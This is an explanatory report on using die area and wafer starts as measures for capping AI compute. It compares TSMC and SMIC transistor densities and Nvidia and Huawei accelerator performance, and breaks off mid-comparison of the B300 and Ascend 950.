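# Die area and wafer starts as measures of AI compute

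## From silicon wafer to AI compute

A cap on AI compute limits the computing hardware that a state or a company may produce or hold for training and running AI models. This hardware consists mostly of accelerators, processors that carry out very large numbers of multiplications and additions at the same time. A cap could limit the combined arithmetic speed of these processors or their number. It could also limit the silicon used to make them, measured in square millimetres of chip or in the number of blank wafers that a factory puts into production. Silicon is an input to compute, so whether a silicon limit works depends on what happens between the blank wafer and the running machine.

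The four most important companies here are Nvidia, TSMC, Huawei and SMIC. Nvidia, the American firm that leads the market for accelerators, owns no chip factories. In its annual report for fiscal year 2026, it lists TSMC and Samsung among the suppliers that make its wafers. TSMC, based in Taiwan, is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. According to its *Company Profile*, it made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025. The Chinese counterparts of Nvidia and TSMC are Huawei, which designs the Ascend line of accelerators, and SMIC, the leading Chinese foundry, which Huawei increasingly relies on to manufacture them.

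### The production chain

An accelerator such as Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B300 begins as a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon 300 mm (12 inches) across. When a blank wafer enters production, the factory (or "fab") records a wafer start, and fabs quote their capacity in wafer starts per month.

Wafer starts are the earliest quantity that a cap could count, and also the least specific to AI, because the same production lines serve phones and laptops. Quarterly estimates from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, add up to about 3.4 million TSMC wafers in 2025 from the two process families that leading accelerators use. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together took roughly a tenth of that capacity for their accelerators, and Apple alone probably used more wafers of the newer family than all four combined. A cap on wafer starts therefore has to apply only to wafers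 for AI logic, and someone has to be able to tell them from the rest.

Over the following weeks, the fab builds circuits on the wafer layer by layer. A lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a sensitive coating, other machines etch the pattern or deposit new material, and the cycle repeats many times. Each generation of this manufacturing process is called a process node, such as TSMC's N3P or SMIC's N+3. The node determines how tightly the fab can pack transistors, the tiny switches that make up every circuit. The number in a name like "4nm" or "7nm" is a label, not a measured length. TSMC makes the B300's silicon on its "4nm" tier, which belongs to the 5nm family.

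The lithography machine repeats the same rectangle across the wafer, and each rectangle becomes a die. The number of dies made means little without their size. Standard machines can print logic dies, which carry the circuits that do the computing, up to about 850 mm². If one discards a 3 mm rim, as Epoch AI does in its model, a wafer has room for fewer than 80 dies of that size. Huawei has moved to smaller dies, probably because a manufacturing defect is more likely to hit a large die than a small one. Its Ascend 910C of 2025 has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, while Epoch AI, in a comparison of Huawei and Nvidia, puts the two dies of the newer Ascend 950 at about 400 mm² each.

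Test equipment checks each die before the factory saws the wafer apart, a step known as dicing. Testing and dicing together take one to four weeks. The share of dies that work is the yield, which Epoch AI's model assumes is 50 to 85 percent for logic at advanced nodes. The good die area, the quantity an area cap would limit, is the number of dies that passed multiplied by the area of each. Two fabs with the same wafer starts can produce quite different good die areas.

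A logic die's arithmetic units need a constant supply of data, so the next step puts the logic dies in one package with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies. In the B300, two logic dies of nearly the maximum size sit beside eight stacks of HBM on an interposer, a layer of dense wiring that links them. TSMC calls this technique chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS). Packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight weeks.

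Packaging adds silicon that does no computing, in the memory stacks and usually in the interposer. A cap on the area of AI logic leaves both out. Packaging also wastes a little good die area, because the logic dies in a failed package are lost. Epoch AI assumes that 95 to 99 percent of packages succeed with the mature version of CoWoS, and somewhat fewer with the newer version that Blackwell needs.

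Now there is a finished chip to count, and a data sheet with its speed. (People in the industry say "chip" both for a single die and for the whole package; here it means the package.) The standard legal measure of that speed is total processing performance, or TPP. The formula stands in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), an export rule of the US Department of Commerce:

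TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies it by 2 because chip makers count each step as two operations in their data sheets. Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number; shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does a chip that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip's TPP differs between number formats, the highest value applies.

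Analysts often express TPP in H100-equivalents, or multiples of the TPP of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. The Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 8,000, or roughly half an H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, compares chips by their 8-bit operations alone, because peak speed usually doubles when the bit length halves, so the choice of measure seldom matters.

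Whether one counts chips or TPP matters much more. In Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026, Huawei makes 1.5 million accelerators, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. In H100-equivalents, Huawei makes 880,000, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million.

The last step is installation. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai and Wistron assemble Nvidia's products, which mostly reach customers as modules or whole racks. One Blackwell system holds 72 accelerators, 36 general-purpose processors, switches and network cards. The processors, switches and network cards also contain logic dies, and the drafters of an area cap would have to specify whether those dies count. A cap on installed compute would avoid this question by adding up the TPP of accelerators in data centres.

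The total for the same production on the same day depends on which stage of the supply chain is counted. Epoch AI therefore counts each component in the quarter when a chip used it. For instance, some Blackwell chips still in production in September 2025 had used logic wafers but no memory or packaging. The gap between stages can be long. Reuters reported that Nvidia held around 700,000 finished H200 accelerators in stock at the end of 2025. All of them would already have counted against a limit on good die area, but not against a limit on installed TPP.

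### Why Chinese and American accelerators come from different processes

Huawei would probably buy from TSMC, as Nvidia does, if US export controls did not prevent it. An October 2022 rule required a licence to send China any chip above a set performance level, including chips made abroad with American technology, which production at advanced nodes depends on. Other controls restrict the sale of advanced lithography machines to China. Epoch AI expects no competitive Chinese replacement until after 2030, which would limit SMIC to 5nm-class or older processes for the rest of the decade. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as the TSMC process Nvidia has chosen for Rubin, its next generation of chips.

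The two industries are not fully separate. Many of the logic dies in the Ascend 910C came from TSMC, which makes it harder to infer a chip's origin from the name on the package. But the trend toward separation is fairly clear, and a cap in square millimetres would apply to two industries that get different amounts of compute from the same die area.

### Why count silicon at all

The size of a piece of silicon can be measured directly, while its performance is often reported by a firm that may have reasons to misstate it. This concern shaped a rule that the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued in January 2025. The agency explained that chip designers may misstate performance to the foundries that work for them. A contract may bar the foundry from studying the design file, and performance is hard to judge even from the file. A customer can also order a modest die and have another company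 package it into something much more powerful. The agency concluded that controls would work better if they relied on properties such as the process node, which it called "immediately verifiable by the foundry".

That argument assumes the foundry wants to catch a dishonest customer. Under a cap between states, the foundry may be on the customer's side, as SMIC would be with Huawei. What the foundry can verify then helps an outside inspector only if the inspector can get into the fab.

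A chip's die area also stays the same however the chip is later used. Its peak speed depends on the number format, and its speed in practice depends heavily on software. Epoch AI notes that the choice of inference framework, the program that runs a trained model, can change performance on identical hardware by more than a factor of ten. Even two reasonable hardware measures can give different results. If Huawei used only Chinese-made HBM in 2026, Nvidia's output would be nearly 200 times Huawei's in arithmetic speed but 71 times Huawei's in memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can read their memory. Negotiators who used die area would not have to choose between those two measures.

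Advanced chips also come from a small number of factories. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90 percent of world capacity at 5nm and below, with a range of 85 to 95 percent. Most of the logic silicon in AI accelerators comes from TSMC's fabs, although the finished accelerators are spread across data centres all over the world.

Die area measures the material used, but the TPP a designer gets from a given area varies. A denser process node fits more arithmetic units into the same area. So does a design that moves other functions elsewhere, as Nvidia does in Rubin by putting the input/output circuits on separate small dies. Nvidia also claims that its planned custom memory, which takes over some of the logic die's memory-control work, will free up 25 percent more compute die area. Clock speed and power supply also affect TPP.

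### Limiting, estimating and cross-checking

How much this difficulty matters depends on what the silicon measure is used for. Limiting compute is the hardest use, because a party under an area cap has a strong incentive to get more compute out of each permitted square millimetre, which weakens the link between area and compute. The choice of component matters too. In 2025 the four big American designers used about a tenth of TSMC's advanced logic capacity, but around 87 percent of its CoWoS packaging and 90 percent of the world market for HBM. A party that wanted to exceed a cap on AI logic would therefore find plenty of other advanced wafers to divert, but much less slack in packaging and memory. Huawei's case is different because HBM limits its output in 2026, so a logic cap set above what its memory supply can serve would not restrict it. Several proposals for international agreements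 on AI would nonetheless use silicon measures to limit compute, mostly by monitoring fabs.

Estimating asks for less, since nobody has to obey an estimate and an honest range of error is acceptable. Epoch AI converts between chips and wafers with a short formula:

logic wafers = chips ÷ (chips' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

Suppose, with invented round numbers, that a wafer holds dies for 30 accelerators, that 70 percent of the dies work and that 97 percent of packages succeed. Each wafer then gives about 20 accelerators, and a million accelerators need about 49,000 wafers. If only half the dies work, they need about 69,000. Estimates of chips from wafers are just as sensitive to yield.

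Analysts can estimate wafer counts from revenue. TSMC reported about $8.0 billion in revenue from 3nm wafers in the last quarter of 2025, which implies 400,000 wafers at Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 each. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, estimated about 385,000. Epoch AI's estimates for the four quarters of 2025 were 4 to 13 percent higher than SemiAnalysis's, perhaps because Epoch AI assumed a fixed price.

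Cross-checking means testing a number that came from another source. A claimed quantity of accelerators implies a quantity of wafers, packaging and memory, and if factories could not have supplied that much, the claim is wrong. Epoch AI tests its own work this way by calculating how often its estimate of what the four designers consumed exceeds world production. For 2025, the probability was near zero for CoWoS packaging and around 5 percent for HBM memory. A silicon measure can be fairly rough and still be useful for cross-checking, provided its error is smaller than the discrepancy being sought. If yields are known only to be between 50 and 85 percent, the measure would expose a party that declared half its true output but would probably miss one that declared nine-tenths.

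## Process nodes and transistor density

Node names are not lengths. If they were, a "3nm" transistor would take up less than a fifth of the area of a "7nm" one. N3P, the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin, is only about twice as dense as SMIC's N+3. That ratio is calculated from the dimensions of the circuits, using a formula that Intel engineer Mark Bohr revived in 2017.

### Why "7nm" is a label

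*The Node Is Nonsense*, by the journalist Samuel Moore, traces the number in a node's name to two dimensions that used to be roughly equal: the length of a transistor's gate, which is the electrode that switches the current on and off, and half the distance from one metal wire to the next. Chip makers shrank both by about 30 percent per generation, which halved the area of a transistor, and named each generation after the new length. In the mid-1990s they began to shrink gate length faster than wire spacing, so the "130nm" node had 70 nm gates. Later, gates became longer than the node's name implied. Intel's "22nm" chips of 2011 had 26 nm gates, and half the distance between their wires was 40 nm.

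In *Let's clear up the node naming mess*, Bohr complained that some companies kept lowering the node number even when transistor density rose little or not at all. He worked for Intel, which had a commercial interest in the complaint because its "10nm" process was denser than TSMC's first "7nm" process, N7. By his formula, Intel's process holds about 100 million transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²) and N7 holds about 91.

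### Gate pitch, cell height and the Bohr metric

Designers build logic circuits from standard cells, which are ready-made blocks for simple functions. The cells sit side by side in rows of equal height. A cell's width is a whole number of contacted gate pitches. The contacted gate pitch is the distance from one transistor's gate to the next, with room for an electrical contact between them. A cell's area is its width times the cell height, which is the height of the row.

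Bohr considered simpler yardsticks and rejected them. Multiplying the gate pitch by the spacing of the wires ignores how engineers lay out the cells. Dividing a chip's total transistor count by its area is no better, because the result depends heavily on how much cache memory the designers included and how fast they wanted the chip to run. He proposed a weighted average of two very common cells. One is the NAND2, a gate with two inputs and four transistors. The other is the scan flip-flop, a much larger cell that stores one bit and lets test equipment read it out:

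density = 0.6 × (transistors in NAND2 ÷ area of NAND2) + 0.4 × (transistors in scan flip-flop ÷ area of scan flip-flop)

The weights reflect the mix of very small and very large cells in a typical design. The formula also requires the width of each cell. Angstronomics, a publication on chip manufacturing, assumes that the NAND2 is 3 gate pitches wide and that the scan flip-flop has 32 transistors and is 19 gate pitches wide, though it notes that large cells vary somewhat between processes.

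The dimensions of SMIC's N+3 come from Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, a report from the teardown laboratory of SemiAnalysis. They cut open Huawei's Kirin 9030, a phone processor, and measured a gate pitch of 57 nm and a cell height of 228 nm in electron-microscope images. The calculation then runs as follows:

- NAND2 area = 3 × 57 × 228 = 38,988 nm², or 0.0390 µm². Four transistors in that area make 102.6 per µm².
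- Scan flip-flop area = 19 × 57 × 228 = 246,924 nm², or 0.2469 µm². Thirty-two transistors in that area make 129.6 per µm².
- Density = 0.6 × 102.6 + 0.4 × 129.6 = 113.4 per µm², which is the same as 113.4 MTr/mm².

Ahmad and Wagner report exactly this figure, so they evidently assumed the same cell widths. With these widths, the formula simplifies to about 1,474,000 divided by the product of gate pitch and cell height, both in nanometres. The 113.4 million figure is the density that a square millimetre would have if standard cells in Bohr's proportions filled it completely, not a count of transistors on the chip.

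Cell width also depends on how neighbouring cells are electrically isolated from each other. Older processes use two dummy gates for this, while newer ones need the space of only one. TSMC's N7 and N6 have the same gate pitch (57 nm) and cell height (240 nm), but N7 uses the wider isolation, which adds one gate pitch to every cell. Switching to the narrower isolation raised density by 19 percent, from 90.6 MTr/mm² in N7 to 107.7 in N6. SemiWiki reports that Intel put its own gain from the same change at about 20 percent.

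### SMIC's N+1 and N+2

SMIC's first process of this kind, N+1, became publicly known in 2022, when the teardown firm TechInsights analysed a Bitcoin-mining chip. *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean* (Jones, 2022) gives the density of N+1's dense logic cells as 89 MTr/mm². The process's gate and wire pitches were no tighter than those of TSMC's older 10nm process. SMIC reached the higher density by using short cells with a narrow break between them, and Jones concluded that N+1 deserved to be called "7nm class".

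Ahmad and Wagner report a cell height of 252 nm for N+2, the process used for Huawei's phone chips from 2023 to 2025. They also say that N+3's gate pitch is 9.5 percent shorter than N+2's, which implies about 63 nm for N+2. If N+2 also uses the narrow break, as N+1 did, the formula gives a density of 1,474,000 ÷ (63 × 252), or roughly 93 MTr/mm².

The gate pitch is the weak point of this estimate. Wccftech's *Huawei’s Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography* reports that TechInsights saw little improvement in gate pitch from N+2 to N+3. If N+2 already had a pitch of 57 nm, its density would be about 103. But the circuit sizes favour the lower density figure. Huawei barely changed the design of its mid-size processor core between the two generations, yet the core shrank by about 22 percent, and the memory arrays shrank by 17 to 18 percent. Shorter cells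 alone would explain a reduction of only 9.5 percent, while cells that were also narrower would explain 18 percent. This evidence is not conclusive, because Huawei also improved its layouts and N+2's memory cells were unusually large.

### The dispute over TSMC's N5

Because TSMC publishes few dimensions, analysts for years used a wrong density figure for its 5nm process, N5. TSMC had announced that N5 offered between 1.7 and 1.84 times the logic density of N7, and analysts multiplied N7's density by a factor in that range to get figures such as 171 MTr/mm².

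Angstronomics noticed that no finished N5 chip came near 171 MTr/mm². Apple's A14, the first N5 chip, has 11.8 billion transistors on about 88 mm², or 134 MTr/mm², whereas earlier phone processors had come close to the calculated density of their process. Angstronomics then measured the cells in microscope images of the Apple A15 and found a gate pitch of 51 nm and a cell height of 210 nm. For these dimensions, the formula gives 137.6 MTr/mm², about 1.52 times the density of N7. To reach 171 MTr/mm², N5 would have needed a gate pitch of 48 nm and a cell height of 180 nm.

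TSMC's factor was correct for a different measurement. The company lays out the same Arm processor core on both processes and compares the areas. A core's area depends partly on how fast it has to run, so TSMC could choose which versions to compare. Angstronomics concedes that a complete core is in some ways a more realistic test than two small cells. Still, the averages for real chips agreed with Bohr's formula, and WikiChip's *5 nm lithography process* now lists N5 at 138.2.

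SMIC's N+3 has two thirds of N5's density if N5 has 171 million transistors per mm², and more than four fifths if N5 has 137.6 million.

Density figures for the 3nm generation also come from outside TSMC. According to SemiWiki, the company's two conference papers on it each gave only one critical pitch. WikiChip's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* (2023) calculates 215.6 MTr/mm² for N3E, the version most customers use, from a gate pitch of 48 nm and a cell height of 143 nm. For N3P, Epoch AI uses about 224 MTr/mm², 4 percent more than the N3E figure. TSMC claims a 4 percent increase for a typical mix of circuits. The increase probably holds for logic cells as well, because N3P is an optical shrink of N3E that reduces all structures on the chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 3nm update*.

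| Process | MTr/mm² | Source | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N7 | 90.6 | Angstronomics | Bohr formula, 57 × 240 nm, wide break |
| TSMC N6 | 107.7 | Ahmad and Wagner | Bohr formula, 57 × 240 nm, from a teardown |
| TSMC N5 | 137.6 | Angstronomics | Bohr formula, 51 × 210 nm, measured on the Apple A15 |
| TSMC N4P (4nm-class) | 143.7 | WikiChip | Listed value, 4 percent above its figure for N5 |
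| TSMC N3E | 215.6 | WikiChip | Calculation from 48 × 143 nm |
| TSMC N3P | about 224 | Epoch AI | Equal to N3E plus TSMC's 4 percent |
| SMIC N+1 | 89 | Jones | Dense logic cells, pitches unpublished |
| SMIC N+2 | about 93 | Derived from Ahmad and Wagner | Bohr formula, about 63 × 252 nm, narrow break assumed |
| SMIC N+3 | 113.4 | Ahmad and Wagner | Bohr formula, 57 × 228 nm, from a teardown |

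All of these figures describe the densest cells of each process. Analysts' estimates for the same process agree closely (WikiChip gives 91.2 for N7), so the arithmetic is less of a concern than what the formula leaves out.

### What a finished chip achieves

Most foundries offer several sets of cells, called libraries. The transistors in these processes carry current through upright ridges of silicon called fins. Adding fins lets a transistor deliver more current but requires a taller cell. On N7, WikiChip lists 91.2 MTr/mm² for the dense cells and about 65 for the high-performance cells. On N5, Angstronomics calculates 137.6 for cells with two fins per transistor and 92.3 for cells with three. It notes that the three-fin figure is close to the average density of Nvidia's H100, a chip from the same 5nm family. The H100 therefore reaches about two thirds of the process's headline density of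 137.6.

N3E covers an even wider range. WikiChip gives densities of 215.6, 182.5 and 124.0 million transistors per square millimetre, depending on the cells. Ahmad and Wagner found only one library in the Kirin 9030, with two fins per transistor. A chip built entirely from N3E's tallest cells would therefore be barely denser than one on N+3, although its transistors would drive more current. The two-to-one gap between TSMC and SMIC applies to dense libraries, which designers of fast chips do not always use.

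Wiring limits density too. The formula assumes that cells fill the available space, but designers can place cells only as tightly as the metal layers above can connect them. A large, fast chip needs more wiring, and the thick lines that deliver power take up some of the space for it.

Analogue and input/output circuits, which contain hardly any standard cells, shrink much less than logic from one node to the next. TSMC reported a density gain of about 1.2 times for analogue circuits on N5, compared with 1.84 times for logic.

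The most important exception is memory. Accelerators keep data close to their arithmetic units in SRAM, a fast type of memory that normally uses six transistors per bit. SRAM cells are very regular, so they pack tightly. On TSMC's 5nm process they reach the equivalent of 286 MTr/mm², according to Moore, twice the density of logic. This probably explains how a phone chip with a lot of cache can average 134 MTr/mm² despite its analogue circuits.

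But SRAM has almost stopped shrinking. One bit takes 0.027 µm² on N7 and 0.021 µm² on N5, and N3E's cell is the same size as N5's. TSMC gives about 38 megabits per square millimetre for the densest memory block on its 2nm process, against WikiChip's estimate of about 34 for N5, two generations earlier. (The part of a memory block that controls reading and writing also takes space. On N+3, Ahmad and Wagner found that the cache arrays reach between 59 and 66 percent of their theoretical density.)

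TSMC's standard example chip is 50 percent logic, 30 percent SRAM and 20 percent analogue circuits. If these are shares of its area on N5, moving the chip to N3E makes the logic 1.56 times denser and shrinks it from 50 to 32 percent of the old area, while everything else stays the same size. The new chip covers 82 percent of the old area, so chip density rises by about 22 percent, compared with 56 percent for logic alone. For N2P, a later process, TSMC claims 1.2 times N3E's logic density but only 1.15 times its chip density.

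SMIC's N+3 process needs 1.9 times as much area as TSMC's N3E for the same logic, but the gap is smaller for memory. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that N+3's densest SRAM cell takes 0.026 µm² per bit, 24 percent more than N3E's. If a chip on N3E had TSMC's standard mix of logic, SRAM and analogue circuits, and the analogue circuits were the same size on both processes, the equivalent chip on N+3 would be about 1.5 times as large. The ratio of logic densities therefore overstates how much extra silicon SMIC needs, and the overstatement is larger for chips with more memory.

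Some published densities do not follow Bohr's method. Epoch AI reports that Huawei's roadmap starts at 155 MTr/mm² for its 2025 phone chip, 37 percent above the calculated density of N+3, even though that chip does not yet stack layers of logic. Comparing Huawei's 155 with WikiChip's 138 for N5 would make SMIC appear to have overtaken TSMC's 5nm process.

### N+4, N+5 and the cost of working without EUV

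SMIC's lithography machines use deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nm. In a single exposure they can print parallel lines about 76 to 80 nm apart. To get closer lines, the fab coats the sides of each printed line with a thin film and then removes the line itself, which leaves two lines of film where there was one. This process, called double patterning, brings the spacing down to about 40 nm. Repeating it (quadruple patterning) can bring the spacing down to about 20 nm. Each round adds steps, masks (the plates that carry the pattern) and chances for layers to be slightly misaligned. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which SMIC cannot buy, use 13.5 nm light and can print many of these layers in one exposure.

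WikiChip estimates that TSMC needed roughly 87 masks for N7 and about 81 for N5 with EUV. Without EUV, N5 would have needed about 115.

N+3's innermost wires are 32.5 nm apart, which requires quadruple patterning, while N6 reaches nearly the same density with wires about 40 nm apart and double patterning. Two other N+3 layers, at 38 and 40 nm, are about as tight as double patterning allows.

Ahmad and Wagner project the dimensions of a possible N+4 node from those of N+3, though SMIC has not announced these figures. SMIC could remove one of the five wiring tracks that run through each cell and move the two types of transistor closer together, which would reduce the cell height to 198 nm. It could also shorten the gate pitch to 54 nm, as Intel did without EUV on its 10nm process. Together, these changes would give a density of 137.8 MTr/mm², matching TSMC's N5. At least one more wiring layer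 would need quadruple patterning, and probably two. Each change is plausible alone, but Ahmad and Wagner expect the combination to be harder than the step from N+2 to N+3, with a longer wait, higher costs and less margin for error.

Shrinking the wires further would gain little, so N+5 would need a different change. SMIC could move the power supply and some transistor contacts to the back of the wafer. This would free space on the front, so cells could shrink to 170 nm with a gate pitch of 53 nm, giving a density of 163.6 MTr/mm². SMIC would then have to thin each wafer and build circuits on the back in precise alignment with the front, which it does not yet do in production.

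In 2022, Jones thought that 5nm and even 3nm processes were theoretically possible without EUV, but only with many extra masks, restrictive design rules and "spiraling costs". He also predicted that SMIC could tighten its pitches to TSMC's level and reach a 6nm-like density. SMIC did this with N+3, though the chip appeared in late 2025 and Jones had thought 2023 a reasonable goal.

Newer nodes are expensive for TSMC too, even with EUV. SemiAnalysis estimated that an N3E wafer costs about 35 percent more than an N5 wafer for at best 56 percent more density, and called this the weakest improvement in cost per transistor in over 50 years. Epoch AI still expects TSMC to keep roughly twice SMIC's density through 2030, and thinks Huawei's accelerators will probably reach SMIC's N+4 node in late 2028.

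A cap in square millimetres would not reflect this cost. A good square millimetre made on N+4 would use as much of the allowance as one made on N+3 but hold about 20 percent more transistors. SMIC would therefore have a stronger reason to move to N+4 under the cap than in an ordinary market, where it could make more wafers instead.

### Which SMIC processes are "7nm-class"

Reports differ on how to classify SMIC's N+3 process. Design & Reuse's *Chinese SMIC Achieves 5 nm Production on N+3 Node Without EUV Tools* (2025) calls it "5 nm-class", and Epoch AI refers to "5–7 nm-class" processes. Ahmad and Wagner call it SMIC's third-generation 7nm process. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) describes it as a scaled evolution of SMIC's 7nm-class technology that remains "significantly less scaled" than TSMC's and Samsung's 5nm processes.

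"SMIC 7nm-class" here means N+1, N+2 and N+3. N+3 is 5 percent denser than TSMC's N6 and 18 percent less dense than TSMC's N5. It falls short of 130 MTr/mm², where WikiChip puts the start of the 5nm generation. N+4 would pass that threshold if it arrives as projected, making it SMIC's first 5nm-class process.

TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argued in March that low yields would make N+3 unviable for large AI dies. By September, Epoch AI listed Huawei's Ascend 950 and upcoming Ascend 960 as N+3 chips, with the 950 using much smaller dies than its predecessor.

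With N+3 included, the 7nm class covers a wide range of transistor densities. N+3 has a calculated density 27 percent higher than N+1, so an inspector who knew only that a die was declared "7nm-class" would be unsure how many transistors its area represents.

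## Compute per square millimetre

How much a die can compute depends on more than its number of transistors. Nvidia's B300 performs 6.75 times as many 4-bit operations per second as Huawei's Ascend 950, but the densest logic cells of the B300's process are only about 1.3 times as dense as those of SMIC's N+3. The B300 also has roughly twice as much logic silicon. The rest of its lead comes from how Nvidia's engineers used the transistors, the transistors' switching speed and the energy each operation takes.

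### From transistors to operations

The peak speed of a square millimetre is a product of four factors:

operations per second per mm² = transistors per mm² × share of transistors in arithmetic units × operations per cycle per arithmetic transistor × clock speed

An arithmetic unit can start a new operation in every clock cycle, so a chip's peak operations per second per mm² equal its arithmetic units per mm² times its clock speed in cycles per second. If the chip can supply and cool P watts per mm², and each operation takes E joules, it cannot sustain more than P ÷ E operations per second per mm², however many arithmetic units it has.

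The process node sets the maximum transistor density. The designer's choice between dense cells and fast ones mostly determines how close a chip comes to that maximum.

The share of a chip's transistors that do arithmetic is almost entirely the designer's choice, and it can be small. In Huawei's 2019 Ascend 910, the forerunner of the 910B and 910C, the 32 cores cover 40 percent of the compute die. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the die as 31.25 by 14.6 mm, or 456 mm², and each core as 1.9 by 3 mm, which makes 182 mm² for all 32. Cache, memory connections and the network between the cores fill most of the rest. The arithmetic units take up well under 40 percent of the die, because the cores also contain small memories and control circuits.

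Designers also choose how many operations a unit performs per cycle. In the Ascend 910, according to TechInsights, each core has 4,096 units, and each unit performs either one 16-bit multiply-and-add step or two 8-bit steps per cycle. Halving the bit length doubles the speed of most accelerators, but this ratio is a design choice, not a physical limit. An 8-bit multiplier needs only about a quarter of the circuitry of a 16-bit one, so four would fit in the same space. Those four would need twice as many input bits per cycle, though, and designers usually avoid adding the extra wiring. The B300's designers added some of it for 4-bit numbers.

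Clock speed depends on both sides. The node determines how quickly a transistor switches at a given voltage, while the designer picks the voltage and decides how much circuitry a signal must cross within one cycle. TechInsights gives a clock of 1.0 GHz for the Ascend 910, which leads to this peak speed:

32 cores × 4,096 units × 2 operations × 1.0 GHz = 262 trillion 16-bit operations per second

CSET puts the fastest version of the chip at 320 trillion operations per second, which implies a clock speed of about 1.2 GHz. Huawei thus got 22 percent more compute from the same die area without changing the manufacturing process.

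The power that a chip uses for switching rises in proportion to its clock speed and to the square of its voltage, and a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage. Epoch AI reports that Huawei's 2026 phone processor, which stacks some of its logic in two layers, used 41 percent less power than its predecessor at what Huawei calls equal performance. The new chip ran at 2.5 GHz and 0.9 volts for this test, and the old one at 2.75 GHz and 1.1 volts. The lower clock speed and voltage alone should save 39 percent. Stacking probably helped by shortening the wires, so that the chip could do the same work at a lower voltage.

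A newer process node also lets a chip run faster at the same power. Ahmad and Wagner compare the fastest core of Huawei's Kirin 9030, made on N+3, with the large core of Apple's M1, a 2020 laptop chip made on TSMC's N5. Both draw about 4.5 watts, but Apple's core is 57 percent faster at integer work. It does 35 percent more work per cycle, so its clock must be about 16 percent faster. The extra work per cycle comes mainly from Apple's design, while much of the faster clock at equal power is probably due to TSMC's process.

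### Seven accelerators at 8 bits

The table below compares chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers. It excludes sparsity speed-ups, which come from skipping multiplications by zero. Nvidia often includes them in its advertised figures. On the H100 they double the peak speed, but only for a model in which half of the relevant numbers are zero.

| Chip | Process | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP at 8 bits | Logic area (mm²) | TPP per mm² |
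|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | TSMC N7 | 624 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 |
| Nvidia H100 | TSMC 5nm family | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 |
| Nvidia B300 | TSMC 4nm-class | 4,500 | 36,000 | about 1,700 | about 21 |
| Nvidia Rubin | TSMC N3P | 17,500 | 140,000 | about 1,700 | about 82 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | SMIC N+2 or TSMC 7nm-class | 800 | 6,400 | 666 | 9.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | SMIC N+2 or TSMC 7nm-class | 1,600 | 12,800 | 1,331 | 9.6 |
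| Huawei Ascend 950 | SMIC N+3 | 1,000 | 8,000 | about 800 | about 10 |

The A100, 910B and 910C process 8-bit integers but not 8-bit floating-point numbers, so the table lists twice their 16-bit speeds. CSET gives 16-bit speeds of 312 trillion operations per second for the A100 and 400 trillion for the 910B. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* gives 800 trillion for the 910C. That agrees with *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a keynote by a Huawei executive, Xu (2025), which gives up to 300,000 trillion operations per second for a system of 384 such chips, or about 780 trillion each.

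Rubin performs 35,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits and half as many at 8 bits. For the B300, Nvidia specifies 13,500 trillion at 4 bits and 4,500 trillion at 8 bits, a ratio of three instead of the usual two. Because the US rule counts the highest value, the B300's legal TPP is 54,000 rather than the 36,000 calculated from its 8-bit speed.

The die areas in the table vary in reliability. Nvidia published the areas for the A100 and H100. The table assumes 850 mm² per die for the B300 and Rubin, which each have two compute dies of nearly the maximum size. If the B300's dies were 800 mm², its TPP per mm² would be 22.5. *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*, from Tom's Hardware, gives the 910B's measured dimensions as 21.32 by 31.22 mm. The 950's area is the least certain figure in the table because it is based on Epoch AI's estimate of about 400 mm² per die.

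Rubin and the Ascend 950 keep their input/output circuits on separate dies. The table leaves out those dies, so both chips' compute per square millimetre looks somewhat higher than it would if they were included.

The process used to make the 910B and 910C is also uncertain. CSET believes that SMIC makes the 910B on N+2, but Tom's Hardware gives the process as N+1. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Huawei used dies from both TSMC and SMIC for the two models.

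From the A100 to the H100, compute per square millimetre rose 3.2-fold, while the calculated density of the process rose only 1.5-fold. Nvidia doubled the operations each matrix unit performs per cycle, raised the clock speed and increased the maximum power draw from 400 to 700 watts. The B300's process is only slightly denser than the H100's, and its compute per square millimetre at 8 bits is only about 9 percent higher.

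Huawei's move from the 910C to the 950 raised TPP per mm² even less, by about 4 percent, although N+3 is about 22 percent denser than N+2. That gain is smaller than the uncertainty in the 950's area. Huawei used transistors for functions that add little to peak matrix speed. Xu says that the 950 devotes more of its compute to vector processing, which handles the steps between the large matrix multiplications. Epoch AI adds that the 950 also uses die area for new hardware that makes it easier to program, in the style of Nvidia's chips.

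### The B300 against the Ascend 950

Epoch AI's comparison at 4 bits gives the B300 13,500 trillion operations per second and the Ascend 950 2,000 trillion. The lead divides up as follows:

- Total lead: 13,500 ÷ 2,000 = 6.75
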